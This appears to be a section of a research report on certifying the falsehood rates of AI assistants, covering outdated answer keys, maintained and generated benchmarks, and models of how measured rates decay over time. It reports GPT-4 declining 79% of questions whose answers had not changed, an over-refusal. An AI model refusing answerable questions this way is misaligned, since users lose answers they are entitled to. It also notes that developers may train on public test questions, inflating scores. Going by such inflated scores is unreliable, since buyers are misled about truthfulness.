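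The certificate should be based on the third row, since it describes the product people use. But the first row matters to companies that build services on the model without search, and to anyone who uses the assistant when search is down. It is also the only one of the three tests that a certifier can repeat later without changes to the web affecting the result, as long as the developer keeps the same version available.

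The results in the first row will get worse as more facts change. Those in the other two rows won't necessarily, because a good search tool can find the new facts too. But they can get worse if the developer switches to a cheaper search service or tells the system to search less often. A certifier therefore needs to record the search tool and its settings along with the model's version.

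## What happens when the answer key is out of date, and how can it be kept current?

An assistant that searches the web for the world's most populous country should now answer India. SelfAware, a 2023 question set, lists the answer as China, so a marker who follows the key counts the right answer as false.

### How much of a test goes out of date?

The example comes from *When Benchmarks Age*, which checked five popular question sets against the facts of July 2025. The researchers used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions and looked up the current answer to each on the web. They then compared the key, the lookup and the answers of eight models released in 2023 and 2024. Their three metrics cover only the time-sensitive questions:

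- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions for which the key differs from the lookup.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which the model's answer agrees with the lookup but not with the key. These are right answers that the key marks as wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of the model's answers that agree with the lookup, minus the share that agree with the key.

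The drift scores ran from 24% to 64%, which sounds alarming but does not mean that a quarter or more of each test was outdated. Multiplying by the share of time-sensitive questions gives much smaller figures for the whole sets:

| Question set | Year | Time-sensitive | Outdated share of time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
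| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The two extreme drift scores don't fit the study's other results. If a model's answer agrees with both the key and the lookup, the key and the lookup must agree with each other. GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed with both for about 61% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, so at most about 39% can be outdated, not the published 64%. On Natural Questions, its answers agreed with exactly one of the two for 35% of the questions, so at least 35% should be outdated, not the published 24%. Both published scores also match, to two decimal places, the share of another model's answers that agreed with the lookup on the same set. This looks like a copying error, and the true range is probably different.

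Reviewers judged the lookup accurate in 89.5% of 105 cases. If the same error rate applies to TruthfulQA, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26%, if every error was a false alarm, to 47%, if every error missed a real change, rather than the reported 37%. Missed changes are quite possible, because the language model was instructed to accept information from the web search even if it was "not the most recent".

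### How an old key changes the falsehood rate

Suppose a model makes one claim in answer to each time-sensitive question. Let *C* be the share of its answers that agree with current facts and *K* the share that agree with the key. The true falsehood rate is 1 − *C* and the measured rate is 1 − *K*, so the error in the measured rate is

(1 − *K*) − (1 − *C*) = *C* − *K*.

This is the Temporal Alignment Gap, as long as the lookup is correct. If time-sensitive questions make up a share *w* of the test and the rest of the key is correct, the error in the overall rate is *w* times the gap. With 20% time-sensitive questions and a gap of 10 points, the test overstates the falsehood rate by 2 points. In the running example of 1,000 claims and a pass mark of 38, a system that makes 30 false claims would appear to make 50 and would fail.

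The real figures for GPT-4o-mini show how much the mix of questions matters. Its gap on TruthfulQA was 15.6 points, which added 3.1 points to its falsehood rate over the whole set. Its gap on TriviaQA was 7.6 points, which added only 0.2 points because so few of the questions are time-sensitive.

Declined questions make the error larger because a falsehood rate counts only the questions a model answers. If a model declines a fifth of the time-sensitive questions, an error of 10 percentage points across all of them becomes 12.5 points across those it answered.

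A small gap can also hide many wrong marks, because the gap equals the Evaluation Misleading Rate minus the share of outdated answers that the key marks as right. For GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ, about 17% of all answers were right but marked wrong, and about 13% were outdated but marked right. About 30% of the marks were therefore wrong, although the falsehood rate was off by only 4.4 points. These marks would badly mislead a certifier who wants to know which claims were false.

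The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 pairings of model and question set. It is negative when a model's knowledge is out of date in the same way as the key. For Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ, the gap was −12.4 points, so the old key made the model look more truthful than it was.

Supplying an old document can reverse the sign of the gap. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers ran the test with and without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was +2.67 points without them and −12.22 with them. From memory, the model was somewhat more up to date than the key. When given the passage, it often adopted the old answer, which counted as correct under a key of the same age. Across all of BoolQ, this would understate the model's falsehood rate by about 1.7 points. The gap also fell for every other model except Llama 2.

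BoolQ is meant to test reading comprehension, so following the passage is the right behaviour there. In a truthfulness test, though, giving a system saved web pages of the same age as the answer key would inflate its score, because it could repeat outdated facts and still be marked correct.

### Graders with old knowledge

Most large tests now use a language model to grade answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, uses ChatGPT to compare each answer with the recorded one. An answer counts as correct if it contains the recorded answer and doesn't contradict it. When the researchers read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with ChatGPT on only two. This is good evidence that ChatGPT follows the key, which means it will also follow a key that is out of date.

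Longer answers cause a different problem, because they contain claims that the key doesn't cover. FreshEval, the automated grader that Vu and colleagues built for their question set FreshQA, has a relaxed mode, which checks only the main answer, and a strict mode, which requires every claim in the reply to be true. The grader receives a list of valid main answers, but it presumably has to judge any other claims using what it learned in training.

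In May 2025, the FreshQA project page still recommended a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 as the grader, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Suppose an assistant correctly names the current pope and adds that the cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025. A grader whose training ended in 2023 can't confirm the date and may mark the reply as false. It may also accept an additional claim that was true in 2023 but is now false.

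FreshEval's ratings matched those of human markers on 96.5% of answers in relaxed mode and 96% in strict mode. But those answers date from 2023, when the grader's knowledge was about as recent as they were. Agreement on claims about 2025 or 2026 could be much lower, and neither Wei and colleagues nor Vu and colleagues measured it.

A certifier can measure the grader's error rates on recent changes and on unchanged facts by having people mark a separate sample of answers about each. The certifier can then use these rates in the correction from *Noisy but Valid*. Giving the grader dated documents for the additional claims should also help.

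### Leaving out answers that change

The easiest way to avoid an outdated key is to ask only questions whose answers stay the same. Wei and colleagues required this for all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Writers could ask who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but not just who her partner is in the series. They also could not add "as of 2023" to a question, because that would make it sound contrived. A second person answered each question independently and judged whether the answer would stay the same. Every question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that the test would be fair to models with cutoffs up to that date.

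Almost all of the cost comes at the start, but the key still contains errors. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and about 3% had real problems, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagree. That is a lot for a certificate with a 5% threshold. If the pass mark allowed at most 38 wrong answers in 1,000 claims and the key marked a perfect system wrong on 28, a real system could make only ten false claims and still pass.

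For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and compared the recorded answers with several sources. During that comparison they dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources.

The earlier estimate of 3% could still be right despite the 12%. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong key will often meet that condition, so their method concentrated the errors before removing them. Any certifier who selects hard questions will also concentrate errors.

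Newer tests still take this approach. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions that must either concern unchanging facts, such as the capital of France, or name a date, such as who was president of the United States in 1995. Countries sometimes move their capitals, as Kazakhstan did in 1997, so somebody should occasionally check even the answers considered unchanging.

*Thomson* (August 2026), a model report, includes results on SimpleQA Verified, so the test is still in use. It is less clear whether anyone is still correcting its answer key. Either way, a certificate that relies on such a test should limit its stated falsehood rate to evergreen claims.

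### Answering the same questions again

Instead of leaving out changing answers, a certifier can keep the questions and update the key. FreshQA does this with 600 questions in four equally sized classes:

- never-changing, such as the breed of dog for which Elizabeth II was famous
- slow-changing, where the answer typically lasts several years
- fast-changing, where it typically changes within a year
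- false-premise, where the system has to point out that the question rests on a mistake.

Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. In a copy of the question set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the question about the first female president of the United States is due for review on 7 November 2028, the day of the next presidential election. Many others are marked only "occasionally".

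Review dates work for scheduled changes but not for unexpected ones such as a resignation. Linda Yaccarino announced in July 2025 that she was leaving X Corp., and the copy now lists "Who is the X Corp.'s CEO?" as a false-premise question, with the answer that the company has no CEO. That entry will have to change again when somebody takes the job, so the maintainers have to check each question's class as well as its answer.

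FreshQA's two marking modes, relaxed and strict, can give very different results. One reply correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the biggest prize at a single tennis tournament but gave the wrong tournament, so it passed in relaxed mode and failed in strict mode. GPT-4 without search scored 46.4% in relaxed mode and 28.6% in strict mode. Strict marking is closer to what a truthfulness certificate needs, but it scores each answer as a whole instead of scoring each claim.

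The maintainers promised to update the answers weekly or on request. The Ecosyste.ms copy of the project page lists 54 editions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025, while a strict weekly schedule would have produced 63. The longest gap ran from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025, a period that included the inauguration of a new American president. The Hugging Face copy is labelled 30 September 2025, and it is unclear whether the updates have continued.

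This is a good record for a research project, but even short lapses matter. In the TREK study of web search, facts that had changed accounted for 86% of annotation errors. A certifier who uses a maintained set should therefore check the date of the latest edition and recheck the fast-changing questions on the day of the test.

If software does the rechecking, it would be better to have it flag answers that differ from the key's, and have a person settle them, than to let it replace answers itself. The lookup in *When Benchmarks Age* was about 90% accurate. Suppose a key has 100 time-sensitive entries, 25 of them outdated. Replacing all 100 answers with the lookup's would reduce the number of wrong entries to about ten. But if the certifier repeated this every week, when only one or two entries had changed, the software would introduce more errors than it corrected.

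Developers can also train on any public question set. New questions about new events avoid this problem, at least for a while.

### Writing and generating new questions

RealTime QA published about 30 questions each week from current news, so its answers had little time to go out of date before the test. The questions required manual work every week, though. According to *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering*, the updates have stopped because of the cost.

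*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that keeps a test current by collecting news articles from the past 24 hours and having GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions about them. The same model then checks the questions and discards any that are unclear or that refer to "the article". A run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $4.21, with $2.48 spent on writing and $1.73 on checking.

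Four PhD students judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear and suitable. Some of the rejected questions tested old knowledge, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born. In a separate check, every recorded answer matched the article it came from. But the articles could still be wrong, since first reports of an event often contain mistakes that journalists later correct. A certifier could wait a few days and recheck the answers before using them.

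OKBench questions are also an unusual sample. A model without search will do badly on a test of yesterday's news, but most of what users ask about is older. The questions don't test whether the model still names a minister who left office two years ago, unless that minister is in the news. The multiple-choice format also lets a system guess some answers correctly, so it makes more sense to report the results separately than to include them in an overall falsehood rate.

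The paper on temporal databases proposes TDBench, another way to generate questions. It starts from a database in which each entry has a start and an end date, such as the term of a president. It looks for combinations of columns, like country and role, that determine a single name at any given time. It then adds a condition about time and writes a database query, which GPT-4o turns into a question in ordinary language. The answer comes directly from the database. When somebody enters a new president, the next run produces updated questions and answers.

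One generated question is which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, but few users would ask for it that way. Simpler questions about the current officeholder are also possible and would be more useful for certification.

The method suits areas where somebody already maintains good records. The researchers applied it to medical and legal databases as well as general ones. But the key can only be as current as the database, and volunteers often update public ones late, as Shrinivasan and Razniewski found with Wikidata. GPT-4o also translated only 91.5% of the queries correctly. If the other 8.5% of questions don't match their recorded answers, those mismatches alone could exceed the 5% threshold, so a person would need to check the wording.

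OKBench and TDBench depend less on one team than FreshQA does, because anyone can run their software. They still need some upkeep, such as replacing GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o when OpenAI withdraws it.

### Sorting questions automatically

A certifier with a large existing question set may first want to know which answers could change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to identify them. Their data set, EvergreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from users of an AI chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question as evergreen or changing. Unlike RecencyQA's labels, these do not show how soon an answer is expected to change.

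The classifier scored 0.906 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637. The best general language model scored 0.875, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. The classifier had trouble with superlatives, and it wrongly labeled both the world's most popular social network and the number of works Stephen King has written as evergreen facts. It also has no access to the current date, which makes questions about recent years difficult.

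If the classifier wrongly flags an evergreen question as changing, someone wastes a few minutes checking it, but if it labels a changing question as evergreen, the outdated answer may stay in the key for years. The first error was twice as common in the test, which is better for a certifier than the reverse. It would still be sensible to have people check some of the questions labelled evergreen.

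Pletenev and colleagues found that 18% of questions in Natural Questions and 6% in TriviaQA have answers that change over time, using samples of 500. *When Benchmarks Age* reports 10% and 2%. The error in the falsehood rate is proportional to the share of such questions, so a certifier who used the wrong method to identify them could underestimate the error by half or more.

Sorting doesn't correct any answers, and corrected answers go out of date too. Natural Questions gives Beijing as the city of the next Winter Olympics. Pletenev and colleagues listed Milan as the right answer in 2025, but that answer has also been wrong since the Milan Games ended in February 2026.

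| Test | How it handles change | Recurring cost | Main weakness | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | leaves out changing answers | low | says nothing about present facts | Verified version in use in August 2026, corrections unclear |
| FreshQA | people update the answers | weekly checks of 600 questions | questions are public and mostly fixed | copy labelled September 2025, later updates unclear |
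| RealTime QA | people prepare new questions | weekly manual work | about 30 questions per edition | updates have stopped |
| OKBench | a language model writes questions from the news | about $4 per edition, plus human checks | covers only recent news | anyone can run it, maintenance unclear |
| TDBench | software generates questions from dated records | keeping the database current | limited to facts in the database | anyone can run it, maintenance unclear |
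| EvergreenQA | a classifier flags changing questions | low | does not update the answers | maintenance unclear |

None of these alone would be enough for a certificate that covers ordinary use. A certifier could combine a large set of questions whose answers stay the same with a smaller set whose answers change, have people recheck the smaller set before each test, and add some new questions every time. Scores would then be harder to compare because each edition of the test would be different.

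### Comparing scores from different editions

Suppose System A makes 30 false claims out of 1,000 in April, and System B makes 36 on a revised test in June. A isn't necessarily more truthful, because the June test may be harder and some of the facts have changed. The certifier can check whether the revised test explains the difference by running the same version of A on it, with search switched off so that changes to the web don't affect the result.

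In this invented example, the June edition keeps 800 of the April questions and replaces the other 200. The certifier has updated the answers to 25 of the 800.

| Questions | Number | A's false claims in April | A's false claims in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept, same answer | 775 | 22 | 22 |
| Kept, updated answer | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Replaced by new questions | 200 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 56 |

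On the June test, A makes 56 false claims and B makes 36, so B now does better. The table shows that 20 of A's 26 additional false claims come from the 25 updated answers. These claims are false in June, so the certifier should count them. The other six come from replacing questions, and may only mean that the new questions are harder. With 200 questions in each group, the difference between eight and 14 false claims could also easily be due to chance.

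The first row is a check on the procedure. Neither the model nor the answers have changed, so A's result should stay about the same. If it changes a lot, the model may be giving different answers each time, or the grader may have changed. To find out which, the certifier can have the June grader mark A's saved April answers against the April key. Any difference from the original marks must come from the grader. This works even if the developer no longer offers System A.

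SimpleQA Verified shows how revising a benchmark can change a model's score. Haas and colleagues reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step of their cleaning. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted, so higher is better. It was similar on the original set (55.1) and the final one (55.6), but it changed more in between. It fell to 54.0 after they balanced the topics and types of answer, then rose to 58.4 after they resolved conflicts between sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. It fell again when they removed 73 questions that leading models all got right.

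Changing the marking rules to accept a range for numerical answers raised the score from 56.5 to 58.4 without removing any questions. The effects of the steps might not have cancelled out so closely for another model, so a certifier should rerun several old systems on a new edition, including some that were not used to select the questions.

For such comparisons, the certifier has to record which edition produced each score. Li and colleagues give every OKBench edition a signature containing the date and time, the version and settings of the model that wrote the questions, and a random code. They ask users to report the signature with their results and to share the questions. FreshQA's dated editions similarly let a certifier mark old answers against the key from the week the answers were given.

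Sharing the questions has a drawback if the certifier wants to reuse them. A developer may train on the kept questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate System B's score on them. The certifier can check for this by comparing B's lead over A on the kept questions with its lead on new questions of the same kind. If B is far ahead only on the kept ones, it has probably seen them before. Keeping the shared questions secret reduces the risk, but outside reviewers then need another way to check the answer key, such as private access.

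## How long does a measured falsehood rate stay valid?

Rerunning an old system on a new edition of a test shows how much its score has changed, but only after somebody has paid for the new edition. A buyer who reads an April certificate in September would like to know in advance roughly how long the April figure stays valid. The closest thing to a direct test is Zhang and Choi's comparison between 2018 and 2021.

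### A confidence cut-off three years later

The 157 changes among the 322 time-dependent questions imply a constant hazard rate of 0.22 per year and a half-life of about 3.1 years, close to the figure for G7 leaders. This half-life is probably too short for time-sensitive claims in general, because annotators had recorded an earlier answer for every question, which excludes facts that could change but never have.

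Zhang and Choi trained a separate model to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, so that the systems could withhold their weakest answers. They chose a cut-off at which 55% of the remaining answers were right in 2018, then measured accuracy at the same cut-off for 2021. It fell to 27.2% for T5, which answered from memory, and to 22.4% for DPR, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The share of false answers therefore rose from 45% to 73% for T5 and 78% for DPR. Giving DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia raised its accuracy only to 25.4%.

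Most of this drop is predictable from the share of answers that changed. Only 51.2% of the questions kept their answer, so if the answers a system got right went out of date as often as the others, 55% accuracy would fall to 28.2%. T5's accuracy was within a point of that. DPR fell almost six points further, perhaps because it was most confident about facts that change often, though the sample is so small that the difference could also be chance. Both systems are old, but a current model whose knowledge stopped in 2018 would lose a similar proportion of its right answers.

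### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi tried to correct the confidence scores by predicting how long each fact would stay true. They built their predictor on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It takes a statement such as "The last Summer Games took place in Athens", followed by the word "lasting" and two blanks, and assigns a probability to each of 13 durations. They trained it on Wikidata facts with known start and end dates, and on news sentences that mention a duration, such as a report of a goalkeeper's 12-month contract.

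The system then multiplies its original confidence by the predicted chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap between training and query. If it is 80% confident in an answer and the fact has a predicted 40% chance of lasting three years, its confidence three years after training is 32%.

The predictor came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. But three years is a large error when most of the answers last between one and ten years. Adjusting the confidence raised DPR's accuracy above the cut-off from 22.4% to 43.5%, but T5's only from 27.2% to 29.3%. Lowering the confidence of every T5 answer by the same amount did slightly better, at 30.5%, so it is unclear how much the individual predictions help.

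The predictor also does not account for how long a fact has already been true. When asked when a volcano last erupted in Iceland, the correct answer is 2010 in the 2018 answer key and March 2021 in the 2021 key. The predictor estimated that the 2010 answer would last ten years, so the system's confidence in it was still high in 2021, although eight of those years had already passed by 2018. (The 2018 key was also wrong, since Icelandic volcanoes erupted in 2011 and 2014.) In another case, the predictor estimated that the number of episodes of a television series would change within a year, but the series had ended.

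Refusing to answer is a cruder solution. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the same questions in 2023, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers hadn't.

### A simple model of the rising rate

A certifier doesn't need to know which facts will change, only how many. The following model is an illustration with invented inputs, not an estimate for any real product. It gives the falsehood rate *f* at time *t* after the test:

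*f*(*t*) = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × Σ *w*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)(1 − e^(−λₖ*t*)).

Here *f*₀ is the rate on the day of the test, measured against a current answer key. The sum runs over classes of claims, such as evergreen, slow-changing and fast-changing. For each class *k*, *w*ₖ is its share of the claims that were true on the day of the test, λₖ is its hazard rate, and *r*ₖ is the share of changes the system detects, for instance by searching the web. The last bracket is the share of the class that has changed by time *t*, and multiplying it by 1 − *r*ₖ gives the share whose changes the system has missed.

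A fact can change several times, but only the latest change matters, so the formula still works if the system is equally likely to pick up each change. The formula also assumes that false claims stay false. This slightly overestimates the falsehood rate, because an old price can become right again when a sale ends.

Suppose a system starts with a falsehood rate of 2% and the certificate's threshold is 3%. Of its true claims, 85% are evergreen, 12% have a hazard rate of 0.2 per year (roughly that of heads of government) and 3% have a rate of 1.5 (roughly that of regular shop prices). The table gives the falsehood rate if the system picks up none of the changes and if it picks up 90% in every class:

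| Time since the test | No changes picked up | 90% picked up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 months | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 6 months | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 years | 12.4% | 3.0% |

Without updates, the system crosses the threshold after just under two months. The fast-changing claims make up only 3% of the total but cause almost two-thirds of the increase up to that point. If they were left out and the starting rate stayed the same, the system would stay below the threshold for about five months.

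If the system picks up 90% of changes, it stays below the threshold for about 4.6 years. That figure is very sensitive to *r*. At 80% it falls to 1.2 years, and at 95% the system never crosses the threshold, because it would miss too few facts even if every time-sensitive one changed. A certifier can't easily measure *r* that precisely. If a system gets 36 out of 40 recently changed facts right, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%, so the validity period could be anywhere from 11 months to unlimited.

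For a quick estimate, a certifier can divide the margin by the falsehood rate's initial rise per year, which is (1 − *f*₀) times the sum of *w*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)λₖ. For the system without updates, this is 6.8 percentage points per year, so a margin of one point lasts about 54 days. The shortcut underestimates how long the margin lasts because it ignores the gradual depletion of the fast-changing class. If the system picks up 90% of changes, the shortcut gives only 1.5 years.

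Some claims in the evergreen class may also change. Pletenev and colleagues mostly treated facts as established if they had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, but even with a hazard rate of 0.01 per year, 78% of facts would stay the same for 25 years. If the 85% of claims in the evergreen class had that rate instead of zero, the measured falsehood rate of the system that picks up 90% of changes would stay valid for 2.7 years instead of 4.6.

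The validity period starts on the day of the test rather than at the model's knowledge cutoff, because grading against a current answer key already counts claims that went out of date in between as false. The cutoff still affects the shares *w*ₖ. If a model without search is tested a year after its cutoff, most of its once-true claims about fast-changing facts have already become false, so its falsehood rate starts higher but rises more slowly after the test.

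### Systems that catch up late

The model treats a missed change as missed until the fact changes again. An assistant with web search may simply find out late, once someone has updated the relevant page and the search engine has indexed it. Suppose it catches every change after a lag *L*. It is then wrong only about facts that changed within the last *L*, so the outdated share of each class levels off at

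1 − e^(−λ*L*).

With the same mix of claims, different lags have these effects:

| Lag | Outdated share, λ = 0.2 | Outdated share, λ = 1.5 | Added to the falsehood rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.1 points |
| 1 month | 1.7% | 11.8% | 0.5 points |
| 2 months | 3.3% | 22.1% | 1.0 points |
| 6 months | 9.5% | 52.8% | 2.7 points |

The longest allowable lag is just under two months, the same as the validity period without any updates, because in both cases the system is missing two months of changes.

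An assistant that has been searching the web for years already has this backlog of errors on the day of the test. If the answer key is current, the measured 2% includes the backlog, and the rate won't rise as long as the lag stays the same. If the certifier compiles the key from pages that are equally out of date, the test will miss these errors.

Search engines face the same problem with their own copies of web pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that each page changes at random with a constant hazard rate, and checked their analysis against data from 270 websites over more than four months. If the engine returns at a fixed interval *I*, its copy is up to date for an average share of the time equal to

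(1 − e^(−λ*I*)) / (λ*I*).

For a fact with a hazard rate of 1.5 per year and a visit every two months, the copy is current 88% of the time and outdated 12% of the time. That 12% is about half the rate for a copy that is always two months old, because this copy is often much newer.

Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that irregular visits are less effective. If a page changes once a week on average and the engine visits it every week, the copy is up to date 63% of the time. If the engine makes the same number of visits at random times, the share falls to 50%.

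A few very late updates can affect the share of outdated facts more than many prompt ones. If an assistant catches nine out of ten changes within a day and the tenth after a year, its average lag is about 37 days. For slow-changing facts, the outdated share is roughly the hazard rate (the rate at which facts change) times the average lag, so a certifier who used the typical lag of one day would greatly underestimate that share.

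A certifier also cannot take the hazard rates from changes to web pages. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) fitted half-lives to pages that a search engine returned for different classes of question. Pages for "timeless" questions had a half-life of 22 days, although the answers to such questions should hardly ever change. The researchers counted any change to a page's main text, and most such edits presumably don't change the answer.

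### Do people ask at random times?

The lag calculation assumes that people are no more likely to ask about a fact just after it changes than at other times. Standard models of web crawling similarly treat changes to a page and requests for it as independent random processes, as *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) explains. But people often ask about something because it has just changed.

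When Steve Jobs died in October 2011, searches for his name went from a negligible share of all Twitter searches to 15%, according to *Fast Data in the Era of Big Data* (2012). Interest also shifts on ordinary days. On average that month, about 13% of the 1,000 most common search terms dropped off the list by the next day.

*Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2024) describes an analysis of 100,000 queries that suddenly became popular on the search engine Yandex in January 2011. Interest in a new event lasted three days on average. The researchers selected only queries that spiked, so their data can't show what share of all questions do.

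People may also ask about an event before sources cover it. *Modeling Collective Anticipation and Response on Wikipedia* (2021) cites earlier research in which views of pages about current events typically rose before editors created new articles. An assistant that relies on such articles would be least able to answer questions about an event when interest in it peaks.

Suppose the system in the example has a lag of one week, and people ask about a fact ten times as often in the week after it changes. If people asked at random times, the lag would raise the falsehood rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. Counting each outdated claim ten times raises it to 3.2%, which is over the threshold. Some of these questions would mention the event and so might prompt a search, but ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture shows that mentioning the event doesn't always do so.

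A short burst of interest in a changed fact matters less for a model without search. A year after the test, most of its outdated answers concern changes that are months old, and people have long since stopped asking extra questions about them.

*Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) notes that later measures of freshness give more weight to pages that people request often. A certifier could weight claims in the same way, but an average weight would miss any increase in questions about a fact on the day it changes. It would be better to sample users' questions over several months, including weeks with major news, and to judge each answer by what was true when the user asked.

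### Clustered changes and a shifting mix of questions

The model gives an average, but facts often change together, as when a government falls and its ministers are replaced. If 40 of 1,000 claims depend on one government and the system picks up no changes, the fall of that government raises the falsehood rate by about four percentage points in a day.

The mix of questions also changes, even when the facts don't. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time, including more questions about health. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that the popularity of topics changed substantially, with more personal and reflective conversations alongside practical tasks.

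Suppose a system makes false claims at a rate of 6% about health and 1% about everything else. If health accounts for 20% of its claims, the overall rate is 2%. If that share rises to 40%, the overall rate reaches the 3% threshold, even though the individual answers are no worse. A shift towards fast-changing facts also shortens the validity period. If such facts made up 6% of true claims instead of 3%, the validity period for the system without updates would be about five weeks instead of two months.

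Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested whether such shifts affect a model's performance. They divided English prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 into 12 periods, then trained small models on prompts from earlier periods and compared them with models also trained on later ones. In one example, a model trained on the first few periods lost 53% of the comparisons on later prompts, won about 30%, and tied the rest.

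They ran similar comparisons between user groups and between places, and report that models lost an average of 73% of them across all three kinds of shift. GPT-4o judged the answers by their overall quality, so the results are weak evidence about falsehood rates, but they are good evidence that a sample of last year's questions may not represent what people ask now.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

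If a certifier finds 20 false claims in a random sample of 1,000, it can be 95% confident that the true rate on that day was below about 2.9%. This bound accounts for sampling error, but it assumes that the questions come from the same mix, the right answers stay the same and the answer key is correct.

None of the changes described above affects the interval. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the rate at the time of testing. If the certifier instead finds 200 false claims in 10,000, the upper limit drops to about 2.2%, but the system without updates will still reach 6.4% after a year.

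Sampling error affects how long the certificate lasts because it leaves the true falsehood rate on the day of the test uncertain. If that rate was 2.5%, which is consistent with the smaller sample, the system without updates crosses the threshold after four weeks instead of two months.

To reflect both kinds of uncertainty, a certifier could run the model thousands of times with different plausible values for the starting rate, the hazard rates, the share of changes picked up and the mix of questions. It could report the date by which 5% of the runs had crossed the threshold. Some of those values would be guesses, but the certifier could at least publish them. Related facts would also have to change together in the simulation, or it would understate the chance of a sudden jump in the falsehood rate.

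### Other models of ageing scores

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation score should carry an expiry date. They suggest that crowdworker ratings might be valid for weeks, a controlled study with human judges for months, and a formal proof indefinitely. An expired score would count as "uncertain, not disproved". They don't measure how quickly scores lose validity and leave this to future work.

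Their periods depend on the strength of the evidence, whereas those in the model above depend on the subject. For changing facts, the subject seems more important, because better evidence makes the starting rate more reliable but doesn't affect how quickly the facts change. A carefully controlled study of an assistant's answers about share prices is out of date within a day, while crowdworkers' ratings of its answers about chemical symbols could hold for decades.

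Gilda and Gilda also cite a shelf life of six to twelve months for fixed tests, because newer models may have been trained on the questions. This is a reason not to reuse an old test on a new model, but it doesn't invalidate the score of a frozen version tested before the questions leaked.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) come closest to measuring how scores go out of date in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They tested 19 versions of openly available models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks, such as answering questions about news articles and classifying patents, and checked how well a model's score on one year's material predicted its score on a later year's. The error grew with the gap between the years, and the largest errors grew most. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error was more than twice as large for a 12-month-old score as for a one-month-old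 score.

This supports the idea that scores lose their value gradually, but it doesn't give a hazard rate. In these tests, later questions replace earlier ones, and each keeps its own recorded answer. The errors therefore come mainly from changes in the questions, which the model above leaves out, not from old answers becoming false. The errors can go in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on later news questions and worse on later tasks matching citations to scientific papers.

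Thomas and colleagues found that predicting the next score from the latest year's score alone reduced the average error by about a third compared with using the mean of all earlier years. A certifier with results from several dates should therefore give the most recent one the most weight, even though it rests on a smaller sample than the combined results.

How quickly a score seems to age can also depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) compared two kinds of question based on research papers. When a language model wrote the questions, the tested models did no worse on papers from after their knowledge cutoffs. When the models had to fill in a blanked-out phrase instead, their accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. A certifier who used only the first kind could conclude that a model's knowledge was not going out of date.

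## When should a certificate expire, and what should trigger a new test?

How long a measured falsehood rate stays valid depends on how quickly the facts change and how many of those changes the system picks up. Existing certificates for AI systems run for fixed periods regardless of either.

### What existing certificates require

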